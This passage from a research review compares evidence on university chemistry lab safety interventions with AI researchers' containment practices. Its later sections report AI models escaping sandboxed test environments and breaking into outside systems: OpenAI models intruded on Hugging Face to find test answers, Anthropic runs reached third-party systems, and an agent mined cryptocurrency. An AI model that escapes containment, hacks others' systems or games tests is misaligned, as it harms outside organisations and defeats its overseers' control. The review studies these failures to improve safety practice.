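Smith calls the UCLA case a "paradigm shift" in what the university expected of its campuses. Ménard and Trant, writing at about the same time, found "no evidence of sweeping, fundamental changes" or major paradigm shifts. The two statements are compatible because Smith was describing one university system under a legal settlement, while Ménard and Trant were describing a discipline. By their count, that discipline has around 10,000 research groups in the United States alone, compared with 712 PIs across all of UCLA's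 experimental sciences.

Ménard and Trant do contradict Gibson and colleagues on a narrower point. They write that observational studies could give a more accurate estimate of PPE use, but wrongly say that nobody had done any. UCLA's inspectors had by then made well over a thousand unannounced visits, and Gibson and colleagues had published the results in 2014. Ménard and Trant quote Gibson from another article, but their reference list does not include the 2014 paper.

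The omission weakens Ménard and Trant's case less than it might seem to, because the UCLA data cover violations at only one university and nobody linked those violations to injuries, the link Ménard and Trant most wanted to see. They acknowledge that the American Chemical Society made safety a core value and worked to improve safety teaching, but they complain that nobody had shown that such efforts made an objective difference. Gibson and colleagues' figures show such a difference for PPE at UCLA up to 2012.

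Ménard and Trant's own evidence that little had changed is weaker. They point out that many of the surveys they reviewed with worrying results describe practice after the UCLA fire. But a survey taken only once can't show whether researchers skipped more precautions before the fire.

Claims of national improvement have the same weakness. Chemistry World's *Lab safety challenges persist 10 years after Sheri Sangji’s death* concluded that the accident had improved laboratory safety across the United States, but that worrying gaps remained. Whether safety improved nationally is the real disagreement with Ménard and Trant, and resolving it would take repeated, unannounced visits to universities that were not bound by a settlement.

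## Which other interventions have been tested in laboratories?

UCLA introduced training, inspections and new equipment together, so its results don't show which of them changed behaviour. Other universities have tried some of these measures separately, as well as new ones such as student safety teams. Most of the evaluations are weak. Ménard and Trant found that evaluations rarely use a control group or random assignment, and that the people who set up a programme usually evaluate it too.

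### Training courses

The most direct test of safety teaching that Ménard and Trant found is a 2014 study of chemistry education by Reniers, Ponnet and Kempeneers. After safety sessions, students reported knowing more about safety and having better attitudes towards it, but their behaviour did not improve. The reported gains are less reliable than the lack of change in behaviour, because students who have just had a safety session know which answers it was meant to produce. If they had exaggerated about their behaviour too, it should have seemed to improve. One study can't show that training never works, but this one fits the evidence that researchers skip precautions they already know about.

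Many other evaluations don't measure how people behave once they return to the lab. Withers, Freeman and Kim, for example, compared classroom and computer-based training on a college campus by measuring what people learned and remembered. Teachers have also tried scavenger hunts, personalised videos, and black lights that show problems with cleanliness.

Most of this research involves undergraduates in teaching laboratories, where the risks are small by design. Ménard and Trant worry that safety rules seem silly in that setting, and that students carry this impression into research laboratories, where the chemicals are more dangerous. This is plausible, but they don't present it as a finding.

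Existing courses may also fail to teach people how to correct a colleague. In a study that Ménard and Trant cite, only 10% of students, postdocs, faculty and staff felt their training had prepared them to help others and to step in when someone was working unsafely. A new student may know that a colleague should be wearing goggles but not know how to tell a fifth-year student to put them on.

### Student safety teams

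Student safety teams try to make that kind of conversation normal. They began with Dow Chemical. Its scientists were surprised by the conditions in university laboratories where they were working on joint projects, and asked the company whether it could help, according to Martin, Miller and Pinkhassik in *Starting and Sustaining a Laboratory Safety Team (LST)*.

The first team started at the University of Minnesota in 2012. Every laboratory in the two departments involved already had a graduate student or postdoc as its safety officer. Seven of these officers volunteered to work with mentors from Dow to assess safety practices and attitudes. The project grew to include regular laboratory tours with reports to PIs, posters about PPE, a clean-up week and training for the safety officers. The students did not take over the duties of the faculty or the EHS office.

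*Resources for improving safety culture training and awareness in the academic laboratory* (2022), from the American Chemical Society's division for chemical health and safety (DCHAS), credits the Minnesota team with having "directly and significantly impacted" the adoption of better practices. This is a supporter's judgement rather than a measured result.

Martin and colleagues interviewed 16 teams, nearly all in chemistry departments. They recommend finding a "champion", such as a faculty member or an EHS officer, who will stay at the university after the students leave. They also suggest starting with a cheap, visible project. The advice is sensible, but they interviewed only active teams, so nobody can tell whether the teams that had gone dormant lacked a champion or had one and failed anyway.

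Even the surviving teams had trouble recruiting members, and several doubted that they were achieving much. Some had set up systems for reporting near misses, but students didn't use them, even though they mentioned near misses in casual conversation. Many teams blamed fear of retaliation. Making the forms anonymous didn't solve the problem, because students thought the details of an incident would identify them. Other students believed that nothing dangerous ever happened in their laboratories. If students won't report near misses to other students, the EHS office probably doesn't hear about most of them.

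Most of the teams' projects cost tens or hundreds of dollars, and some teams have an annual budget of $1,000 to $5,000. One university pays a final-year student the same as a teaching assistant to run its team. A team at that price would be worthwhile if it prevented one serious injury in many years, but nobody could detect such a small effect by counting injuries.

Companies also give students a career reason to take part. Dow and ExxonMobil, which recruit from the universities they help, tell students that employers expect new scientists to understand safety. That may persuade students more than another safety poster would. But working on the team takes time away from research, and several teams met with little enthusiasm, or outright rejection, when they first presented their ideas.

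Much of the teams' work is communication, such as newsletters, posters and short safety talks before seminars. A few projects deal more directly with laboratory work. Some teams put stickers on equipment to show whether to touch it with gloves on or off, and some inspect each other's laboratories before the official inspectors arrive. Counting violations during these inspections would be an easy way to check whether a team is making a difference. Martin and colleagues say the movement now needs measures it can track.

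### Daily checks and peer observation

One research group at UCLA did have its results counted by outsiders. Staehle, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *An Approach To Enhance the Safety Culture*, describe three practices that their group adopted:

- Members took turns inspecting the laboratory twice a day, paying attention to minor rules that people often overlook.
- The group held frequent safety discussions, each followed by a quiz.
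- Anyone leaving a reaction to run overnight posted a form at the laboratory entrance describing the hazards, so that colleagues and emergency crews would know what was inside.

When students take turns inspecting the lab, those who note other people's uncapped bottles will probably notice their own. The checks also happen far more often than an EHS office could do them, and the inspectors know the experiments.

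Staehle and colleagues compared the environmental health and safety office's inspection records for their group with those for every other experimental group in the chemistry and biochemistry department from 2011 to 2013. Inspection problems fell faster in their group, which they attribute to the new practices. UCLA was tightening safety everywhere in those years, so a fall in their group's problems would mean little without the comparison.

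The evidence is thin because only one group tried the practices. Some groups would have improved faster than others without them, and any one group has an even chance of beating the median. This group also chose to take part, so its members may have cared more about safety to begin with. It adopted all three practices together, so it is impossible to tell whether the daily checks or the quizzes had more effect. The group's PI and the head of the EHS office both co-wrote the paper. A better test would recruit twenty willing groups and start the checks in ten of them, chosen at random.

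Shariff and Norazahar tested a similar intervention in chemical engineering laboratories, where students reported on each other's unsafe behaviour. According to Ménard and Trant's summary, problems with PPE, untidy workspaces and horseplay became less common during the study, but mobile phone use did not.

Reports more likely fell because students changed the habits they didn't mind giving up than because they got tired of reporting their friends. If they had got tired, reports of phone use should have fallen too. Those reports didn't fall, although this is only weak evidence. The study doesn't show whether students would keep their goggles on once their classmates stopped watching.

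### Staff who work out what the rules mean

Daily checks are useful only if the people doing them know what counts as a violation. Huising and Silbey (2011) found in *Governing the gap* that this is often unclear. From 2001 to 2007, they and a team of ethnographers observed staff at a research university they call Eastern University. They sat in on meetings, worked in laboratories and traced how staff resolved more than 30 questions about safety rules.

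Eastern, a university with more than 500 laboratories, had a good environmental record, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recorded over 3,000 violations there in a five-day inspection. The university and the EPA both regarded all but one as minor. The major one was that nobody could say who was responsible for what, and that practices varied widely between laboratories. In a court-approved settlement, the university promised to build a management system for environment, health and safety within five years.

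The new system made scientists and their departments responsible for compliance, which separate groups of specialists in radiation, biosafety and other hazards had previously handled. Departments got safety coordinators, who inspected laboratories and persuaded researchers to fix problems. They had worked in laboratories but were not experts in the hazards. The specialists mostly ignored the coordinators, and the official checklist was little help. One item was whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use", but the checklist defined neither "appropriately" nor "not in use".

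A researcher asked the coordinators what people could pour down a laboratory sink. They had heard conflicting answers, so they asked specialists, scientists, building staff and one coordinator's spouse. Some scientists were pouring chemical waste down small drains inside their fume hoods because they believed that a treatment system in the basement would purify it, which the coordinators called "alchemy in the basement".

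The belief had once been true in some buildings. One old building had treated its waste water, and several from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralised acid. Later renovations removed some tanks and disconnected others. The specialists had based their advice to each laboratory partly on its plumbing, but they had not explained this. When scientists moved to another building, they kept the old habit and taught it to their students. The habit had started as correct advice, but it spread through apprenticeship, as bad syringe technique did at UCLA.

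The coordinators decided that the plumbing was too confusing for individual advice, so they pressed for a single sticker, now above sinks across the university, that lists 11 categories of substance allowed down the drain. Researchers must bottle everything else for collection. The specialists correctly objected that no single rule could suit every laboratory and that this one would create unnecessary waste. The coordinators accepted the extra waste because they thought more people would follow a simple rule, and they planned to allow exceptions where a laboratory had suitable drains.

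Huising and Silbey call this approach "relational regulation". Staff learn how people, buildings and offices depend on one another, and use that knowledge to keep practice close to the rules without expecting perfect compliance. The coordinators compared problems at weekly meetings, asked anyone who might know the answer, pieced together conflicting accounts and settled on a rule that researchers could follow.

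Three conditions made this possible. The EPA was going to come back and check, so the coordinators could not just accept what the scientists preferred. The coordinators had few fixed duties, so they had time to investigate the plumbing. Their managers also let them decide how to work. An inspector who has to complete several visits a day would have much less chance to do this.

The EPA declared Eastern compliant in the seventh year after the settlement. It acknowledged that the university still sometimes broke rules, but was satisfied that the university could now detect violations and respond to them. This is a better outcome than new documents alone, but it is a regulator's judgement about compliance rather than a count of injuries.

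The study is good evidence of how the coordinators worked, but weak evidence of how much difference they made. Huising and Silbey deliberately chose a university that was committed to improving and had money to spend, and they had no comparison university. Eastern also introduced databases, manuals and training at the same time. Some coordinators never joined the group, and several of those left within months. Comparing their departments with the others would have been a natural test, but Huising and Silbey leave the differences between coordinators to future research.

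Partial compliance is also more acceptable for some hazards than for others. Occasionally pouring the wrong liquid down a sink usually does little harm, so a rule that most people follow is a clear improvement. Explosives need a fixed limit and someone to enforce it, as the Texas Tech accident showed, although a person who knows the laboratory may still be the best one to explain why the limit exists.

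*Why do laws need to be practical?* (Silbey, 2019), a later paper on Eastern, reports that chemists and biologists both complied, but in different ways. Chemists generally treated safety as part of chemistry, while biologists saw the system as one more institutional burden and delegated it. Delegating was easier for biologists because their laboratories usually had permanent managers and technicians, whereas chemistry groups relied almost entirely on students and postdocs, who soon leave. Silbey calls the comparison a natural experiment, but the departments differed in too many ways to isolate one cause. The comparison does suggest that PIs need not be enthusiastic about safety if they employ someone whose job is to manage it.

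*Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, a later paper by Huising and Silbey (2013), describes one university's attempt to curb its faculty's habit of ignoring rules. According to Ménard and Trant, the attempt's main elements were inspection teams, a register of laboratories and compulsory courses, much like UCLA's.

### Funders and journals

Outside organisations can also put pressure on PIs directly, since PIs need grants and publications. After the Texas Tech explosion, the Department of Homeland Security required a safety plan from its university research centres. A funder has an advantage over an ordinary inspector because it can ask about hazards before the experiment starts and can withhold money.

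A required plan shows only that a university has written one. The PIs at Texas Tech had not read all of their Chemical Hygiene Plan, and researchers might not read all of a new plan either unless the funder visits the laboratory or asks students what the plan tells them to do. The settlement at Eastern had more force because the EPA was going to return.

Journals have less influence over the original experiment, because they receive the paper only after the experiment is finished. The warnings they publish protect the next chemist who tries to repeat it. Before the American Chemical Society's 2017 rule, only 8% of the chemistry journals that Grabowski and Goode identified asked for safety information. The rule leaves the decision to authors and reviewers.

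Ménard and Trant called for a repeat of Grabowski and Goode's search for warnings about dangerous compounds, to find out whether the rule had changed what chemists publish. This would take little effort, and journals without such a rule could serve as a comparison. More warnings might not make laboratories safer, because many researchers don't look for safety information when they plan a procedure. A warning inside the published method might still reach them, because they have to read the method to repeat the experiment.

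### Inspections chosen at random

The best evidence that any safety intervention prevents injuries comes from ordinary workplaces. Between 1996 and 2006, Cal/OSHA randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones.

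Choosing workplaces to inspect at random avoids a problem that undermines most studies of inspections. Regulators often visit a workplace because it has just had an accident, so injuries can fall afterwards through regression to the mean, even if the inspection had no effect.

Inspectors also often tell firms to keep better records, which can make injuries seem to rise. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s after OSHA fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. He and his colleagues avoided this problem by counting workers' compensation claims, because inspections give firms no new reason to report them.

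Injuries fell by 9.4% in the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. If both estimates are right, the average injury cost about 18% less, which suggests inspections prevented some of the worst injuries or made them less severe. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the study covered.

Levine and his colleagues found no sign that inspections harmed the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated effect on employment was +2.7% (95% confidence interval −0.5% to +5.8%). The interval for sales was −8.4% to +8.8%, so the study could have missed a fairly large fall in sales.

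Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. About $33,000 of that was a direct saving in compensation costs. The rest was indirect savings, such as avoided lost production, which Levine estimated using a multiplier from a survey of business executives.

Levine called the study a randomised controlled trial. The Department of Labor, in a review under the same title, disagrees and rates its causal evidence as "moderate". The researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw for inspection, so they chose comparison firms by matching on industry, region and size. The reviewers are right about the design, but they also found that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, so the result is still much more convincing than a before-and-after count.

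The same researchers later studied a federal programme in which the full list of workplaces was available. OSHA used a lottery to choose which of the most hazardous sites to inspect, and the study covered 13,251 of these sites. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that, over four years, the sites selected by the lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the selected sites, and the estimated reduction at the inspected sites was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5% standard.

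The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries, or 9%, over five years. The extra year explains only a little of the increase. A more likely reason is that OSHA later inspected 24% of the sites that had lost the lottery, which made the two groups more alike, and the 4% figure does not correct for this. Together, the studies suggest that one inspection prevents between a few per cent and a tenth of serious injuries at a dangerous workplace.

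Johnson and colleagues also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing sites where inspections would help most. Choosing the sites with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well. A university could do something similar if it had good accident records. At Northwestern University, Gosavi and colleagues used eight years of incident reports to choose hand injuries as the target of a prevention campaign. Ezenwa and colleagues report that the campaign was launched successfully, but not whether it prevented any injuries.

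The workplace studies found that inspections reduced injuries, which makes it less plausible that safety measures generally encourage people to take greater risks. Ménard and Trant suggest that PPE might have this effect on researchers, as some people argue bicycle helmets do on cyclists. The studies can't rule this out for goggles in particular.

### Would the same inspections work in universities?

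The California firms resembled research groups in that they had a single site and an average of 34 employees, so the person in charge could probably see most of what went on. But when employees are injured, a firm's owner loses work and pays more for insurance, and the owner can be fined for violations, while the university usually pays for a PI's mistakes.

The hazards differ too. The firms in the 2012 study were about three times as dangerous as the average Californian firm, so they had more injuries to prevent. Their work was probably more repetitive than research, where an inspector may never have seen the experiment before. In Hawaii, the inspector did not recognise that the gas tank was dangerous. Compensation records would also omit students who are not employees, so a university that copied the study's method would overlook some of the people most at risk.

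A single university would struggle to repeat the study. If it inspected a random half of its research groups and inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%, it would need about 3,200 recorded injuries to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 injuries a year, recording that many would take 32 years.

Measuring behaviour would be much faster. Suppose inspectors find someone without the right PPE on one in five unannounced visits, and the university wants to know whether a new programme halves that rate. About 400 visits, split equally between groups with and without the programme, would give the same 80% chance of detecting the change. UCLA made more than twice that many visits in 2012.

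### Ranking the interventions

The list below ranks interventions by the kind of outcome they affected, with injuries first, then observed behaviour, then compliance, and finally knowledge and opinions. Within each kind, interventions with stronger evidence come first.

| Intervention | Best outcome shown | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|
| Random workplace inspections | Fewer injuries | Strong, with a lottery or close matching, but not in university laboratories |
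| UCLA's unannounced inspections and other reforms | Fewer PPE violations | Moderate, with many visits but no comparison university |
| Daily checks, quizzes and overnight forms | Fewer problems found by official inspectors | Weak to moderate, with one group compared with the rest of its department |
| Peer observation | Fewer unsafe acts reported by other students | Weak, with no evidence on whether the change lasted |
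| Relational regulation | Compliance good enough for the EPA | Weak on cause and effect, though based on six years of observation |
| Safety teaching sessions | More self-reported knowledge and better attitudes, but no change in behaviour | Weak, with one study of students |
| Student safety teams | Favourable opinions from supporters | Very weak, with interviews only at surviving teams |
| Funders' safety plans and journal warnings | New requirements, with no measured effect on behaviour | Very weak, with only a baseline count for journals |

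## How widely do AI researchers follow containment norms?

Nobody seems to have measured how many AI researchers isolate the systems they experiment on, so the claim that they rarely do is unproven. Indirect evidence suggests that practices differ between groups, though little is known about university researchers. Frontier companies, which build the most capable models, contain their riskiest experiments but have sometimes been slow to notice when a barrier failed. Many software developers now use AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running commands or editing files. In one survey, about half of these developers said they restricted what their agents could access, and far fewer said they kept a record of what the agents did.

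### University researchers

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about their beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, including academics, industry staff and safety specialists, on their familiarity with safety research and how various arguments about risk changed their views. The survey was designed to explain why experts disagree, so it can't show whether academics who worry about AI risk run their experiments in a sandbox. Nearly all chemists surveyed said they valued safety, but far fewer said they always wore a lab coat, so concern about AI risk may not lead researchers to take precautions either.

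There are few studies of practice, partly because AI safety researchers seldom study people. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a review of 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025, found that about 1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system. Research on chemical safety, by contrast, has plenty of questionnaires but few objective measurements.

Published papers could supply some of the missing evidence. Grabowski and Goode searched chemistry articles for safety warnings, but nobody appears to have searched papers on hazardous model behaviour for descriptions of containment. The checklist that some machine-learning researchers attach to their papers would be a poor substitute for such a search, because its question about safeguards covers the responsible release of data and models, not isolation during the experiment. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents that operate computers plan safely,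 answers yes and mentions sandboxed imitation tools and the exclusion of real passwords. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a paper on training agents to do machine-learning research, answers "N/A" because the team released nothing high-risk. The team may have used a sandbox too, but the question gave them no reason to mention it.

A direct survey of academic groups that build agents looks feasible. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) catalogued agents from companies and universities in *The AI Agent Index* and found that developers disclosed little about safety. But the team behind the next edition reports that academic groups often replied when the index's compilers wrote to them.

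### Frontier companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, contains the most recent independent ratings of companies' safety practices. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades are a weak measure of containment because most of the indicators cover other subjects, such as watermarks, military contracts and whistleblowing. The most relevant indicator, on internal monitoring and control, is one of four in the "existential safety" category, where no company scored above D+. That category also covers long-term strategy and support for outside research, so a company with excellent sandboxes could still score badly. Other indicators include whether a company answered the Institute's survey and whether it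 endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, neither of which shows how it runs experiments.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores containment separately and gives Anthropic's written policy 40%, partly because the policy describes the measures for the company's newest models in general terms. The score applies to the written policy, and the company may do more or less in practice than it has committed to.

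Companies' reports of their own failures are better evidence of practice. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities, which made the isolation more important.

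The company's later technical report describes several warnings:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices agents communicating unexpectedly and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have compromised an internal service and take it offline |
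| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | The activity that leads to the Hugging Face intrusion begins |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has suffered an attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |

OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Its staff fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests, and the agents then got out through a different weakness. Similarly, before the Hawaii accident, the PI advised against using the small vessel that had sparked, but the large tank stayed in use. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which investigated and made repairs within two days, whereas nobody in Hawaii analysed the first explosion.

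The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment. Neither company knew this until the search. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem. Harran made a similar mistake at UCLA when he believed that a postdoc had trained Sangji but did not check.

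Both companies clearly expected their staff to contain dangerous tests, but they fell short in checking that the barriers worked and in acting on warnings. The incidents can't show how common such failures are across the industry, because they come from two companies that chose to publish, and a company that never searched its records would have nothing to report.

### Developers who run AI agents

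The best figures on everyday practice come from developers, most of whom are not researchers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use AI agents to write software. For each of five risks, including leaked passwords and unsafe commands, between 62% and 68% were very or extremely concerned. Yet 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking at it closely.

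Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This doesn't mean that hearing about problems makes people careless, since developers who follow security news may also be more honest about their own habits.

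Quick approval does little harm if the agent is in a sandbox with no passwords and no network connection, but developers who watch their agents less closely don't seem to compensate by using more barriers. Wu and colleagues compared the independence developers gave their agents in 11 kinds of work with their use of ten safeguards, and found no significant link in any of the 110 comparisons.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what companies publish about 30 widely used agents. It found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety. The table shows how these findings and the survey's relate to the five practices that count as containment.

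| Practice | Best available figure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent in a sandbox | Documented for 9 of 30 agents | Measures what companies disclose, not what users do |
| Limiting what the agent can reach | 53% of surveyed developers | Self-reported, from volunteers |
| Logging what the agent does | 20% of surveyed developers | Does not show whether the agent could alter the log |
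| Securing the model's weights | None | Most agents use a model whose weights another company holds |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | None | |

Probably more than 9 of the 30 agents have a sandbox, since Staufer and colleagues could count only what they found in public documents, and just four companies gave them substantive comments. The survey's figures may be too high or too low, because Wu and colleagues recruited people through social media and a paid research platform, then discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions, mostly for implausibly fast answers.

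One result suggests that developers do not yet share a norm. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave an agent, while the kind of work explained only 2%. If developers all matched their precautions to the risk, the kind of work should have a strong effect. The measure is rough, because independence is not the same as containment and the kinds of work, such as testing and documentation, are not ranked by danger. Even so, 39% of developers gave agents a high degree of independence in security and compliance work.

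### Do the laboratory explanations fit?

Containment slows AI research, but the evidence that researchers skip it to save time is weaker. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI imposed strict controls "at the cost of research velocity". In chemistry, by contrast, Galasso and colleagues found no clear loss of output from stricter rules. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that time pressure was one factor in how closely they checked an agent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that rewards for novelty and fast publication lead AI researchers to give too little weight to rare disasters, but does not measure this effect.

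A better explanation is that harm is rare and invisible. Anthropic's six affected runs out of 141,006 are a rate of about one in 23,500. At that rate, a team with the same hidden fault would have a 96% chance of seeing nothing go wrong in 1,000 runs. This assumes the runs are independent, but four of Anthropic's six came from the same test. In practice, most teams would see no incidents, and an unlucky one might have several at once.

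AI researchers can also miss an incident, whereas a chemist notices a fire. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic's own search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found only in August while gathering records for an outside reviewer. A research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME to write software when the agent acted "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox", according to the team's paper, quoted in Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The researchers found out only because the company's firewall flagged strange activity from the training servers, according to heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*. They then tightened the restrictions.

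There is little evidence about the autonomy of group leaders. A professor who runs an AI group probably has as much independence as one who runs a chemistry group, but no study seems to have linked this independence to containment. Companies have managers above their researchers, although the Future of Life Institute criticises OpenAI for letting its leaders override the company's safety advisory group. The institute also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the executives' agreement. Both criticisms concern executives' power, which is a different problem from a professor's control over a research group.

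Informal training is equally hard to assess. Nobody seems to have studied how doctoral students learn to set up a sandbox, but Salerno and colleagues cite a study of "skills", files of instructions that developers write for their agents. Developers often copy these files from one another and adapt the practical steps, but leave the limits on the agent's behaviour largely unchanged. Copying can spread sensible limits as well as bad habits, but someone who copies a limit without understanding it may not notice when it no longer suits the task.

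A lack of authority among safety staff does not explain the company incidents well. OpenAI's staff could take a compromised service offline, and did so on 5 July. A week earlier, on-call staff had judged that the test could continue, and OpenAI reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the communication between agents. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious records.

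Authority also helps little if the equipment fails. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused a training run in September after another model reached the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

The explanation may apply more strongly in universities. EHS offices developed to oversee work with chemicals, organisms and radiation, and it is unclear whether any of them inspect AI experiments.

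### What is different about AI?

AI researchers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, whereas chemists agree that tert-butyllithium burns. Some AI company leaders also doubt the danger. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the leaders of Mistral, the lowest-rated company, for consistently downplaying the risks of frontier AI. A researcher who sincerely believes there is no hazard has a reason to skip containment that a chemist who skips goggles does not have.

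The disagreement over whether AI threatens humanity matters less than it did, because the incidents of 2026 involved intrusions into real computers. Someone can doubt the larger threat and still agree that an experiment should not break into another company. Resolving the dispute might not change behaviour much either. In the developers' survey, people who were more concerned took some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from their instructions, but were no more likely to use safeguards on the agent.

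The harm also tends to fall on outsiders. A chemist who skips goggles risks their own eyes, but OpenAI's incident did not affect its products or its customers' data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had to deal with the attack and reported it to the police before learning that OpenAI's models were responsible. If outsiders bear the harm and may never trace it back, the researcher's own expected loss (δ in the economists' model) can be close to zero even when the harm is large. Large AI companies have reputations to protect, but a small group whose agent damages an outsider's server may never hear about it.

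Some AI precautions also require attention far more often than a lab coat does. Many agents ask for permission before they act, and a developer may have to answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

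Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. That can't explain why refusals became rarer as sessions went on, because it was equally true throughout. Fatigue is the most likely reason, unless the testers who reached 50 requests were those who clicked fastest.

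A permission request depends on the user every time, like goggles, whereas a sandbox is more like a fume hood. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure it for each new capability. A developer who tires of this can give the agent broader access than it needs.

### Is light containment reasonable for most models?

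Much AI research probably needs little containment, as is true of biology at the lowest biosafety level. Even within AI safety, *Whose Safety?* reviewed 2,182 papers and found that only 28 (1.3%) were about controlling AI systems, deceptive behaviour, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. More than a third were about interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which researchers can often do without letting the model act on anything. The 1.3% may understate the share of hazardous work, because nearly all the papers came from academic conferences, and companies often publish their tests of dangerous capabilities elsewhere.

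Unnecessary rules can also do harm. If an agent asks permission for every trivial step, its user is more likely to miss the dangerous one. Norms should be proportionate to risk, and Salerno and colleagues found roughly this pattern among practitioners, who were comfortable giving agents limited, low-risk access and drew firmer lines around sensitive data and destructive actions.

It is hard to decide which experiments are low-risk, because the topic of the research is a poor guide. OpenAI's first warnings in May came during ordinary training, and one of the tasks was to complete a spreadsheet. ROME's developers were training it to write software, not to attack anything. Developers also do not reliably take more care when the stakes are higher. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were more likely than others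 to approve agents' actions without close review, for six of the seven types of action.

The containment a system needs depends more on what it can do and reach than on its task. An agent that can run commands and connect to a network needs a barrier that someone has tested, even if its task is dull. Researchers can also grant access deliberately as part of an experiment. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an Anthropic model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

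## What has been tried to change AI researchers' precautions, and did it work?

Most attempts to change AI researchers' habits have focused on what researchers publish or what their employers promise. Only a few have focused on how researchers set up experiments, and hardly anyone has measured whether these attempts changed behaviour.

### Impact statements, checklists and ethics flags

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, required authors to add a statement about the broader impact of their work, covering both good and bad outcomes. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) recount in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the organisers gave little guidance and that authors were confused about how the statements would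 be assessed.

Nanayakkara and her colleagues read 300 of the statements and sorted them by theme, such as how specific they were, whether they mentioned privacy or jobs, and what remedies they proposed. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 and compared them by subject, country and type of employer. Both studies describe what researchers wrote, so they can't show whether a team that wrote a thoughtful paragraph about misuse had used any safeguards in its experiment.

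In 2021, NeurIPS replaced its broader impact statement with a checklist, which authors still attach to their papers. The checklist has no question about isolation during the experiment. That year the conference also adopted ethics guidelines, conditionally accepted several papers and rejected one on ethical grounds.

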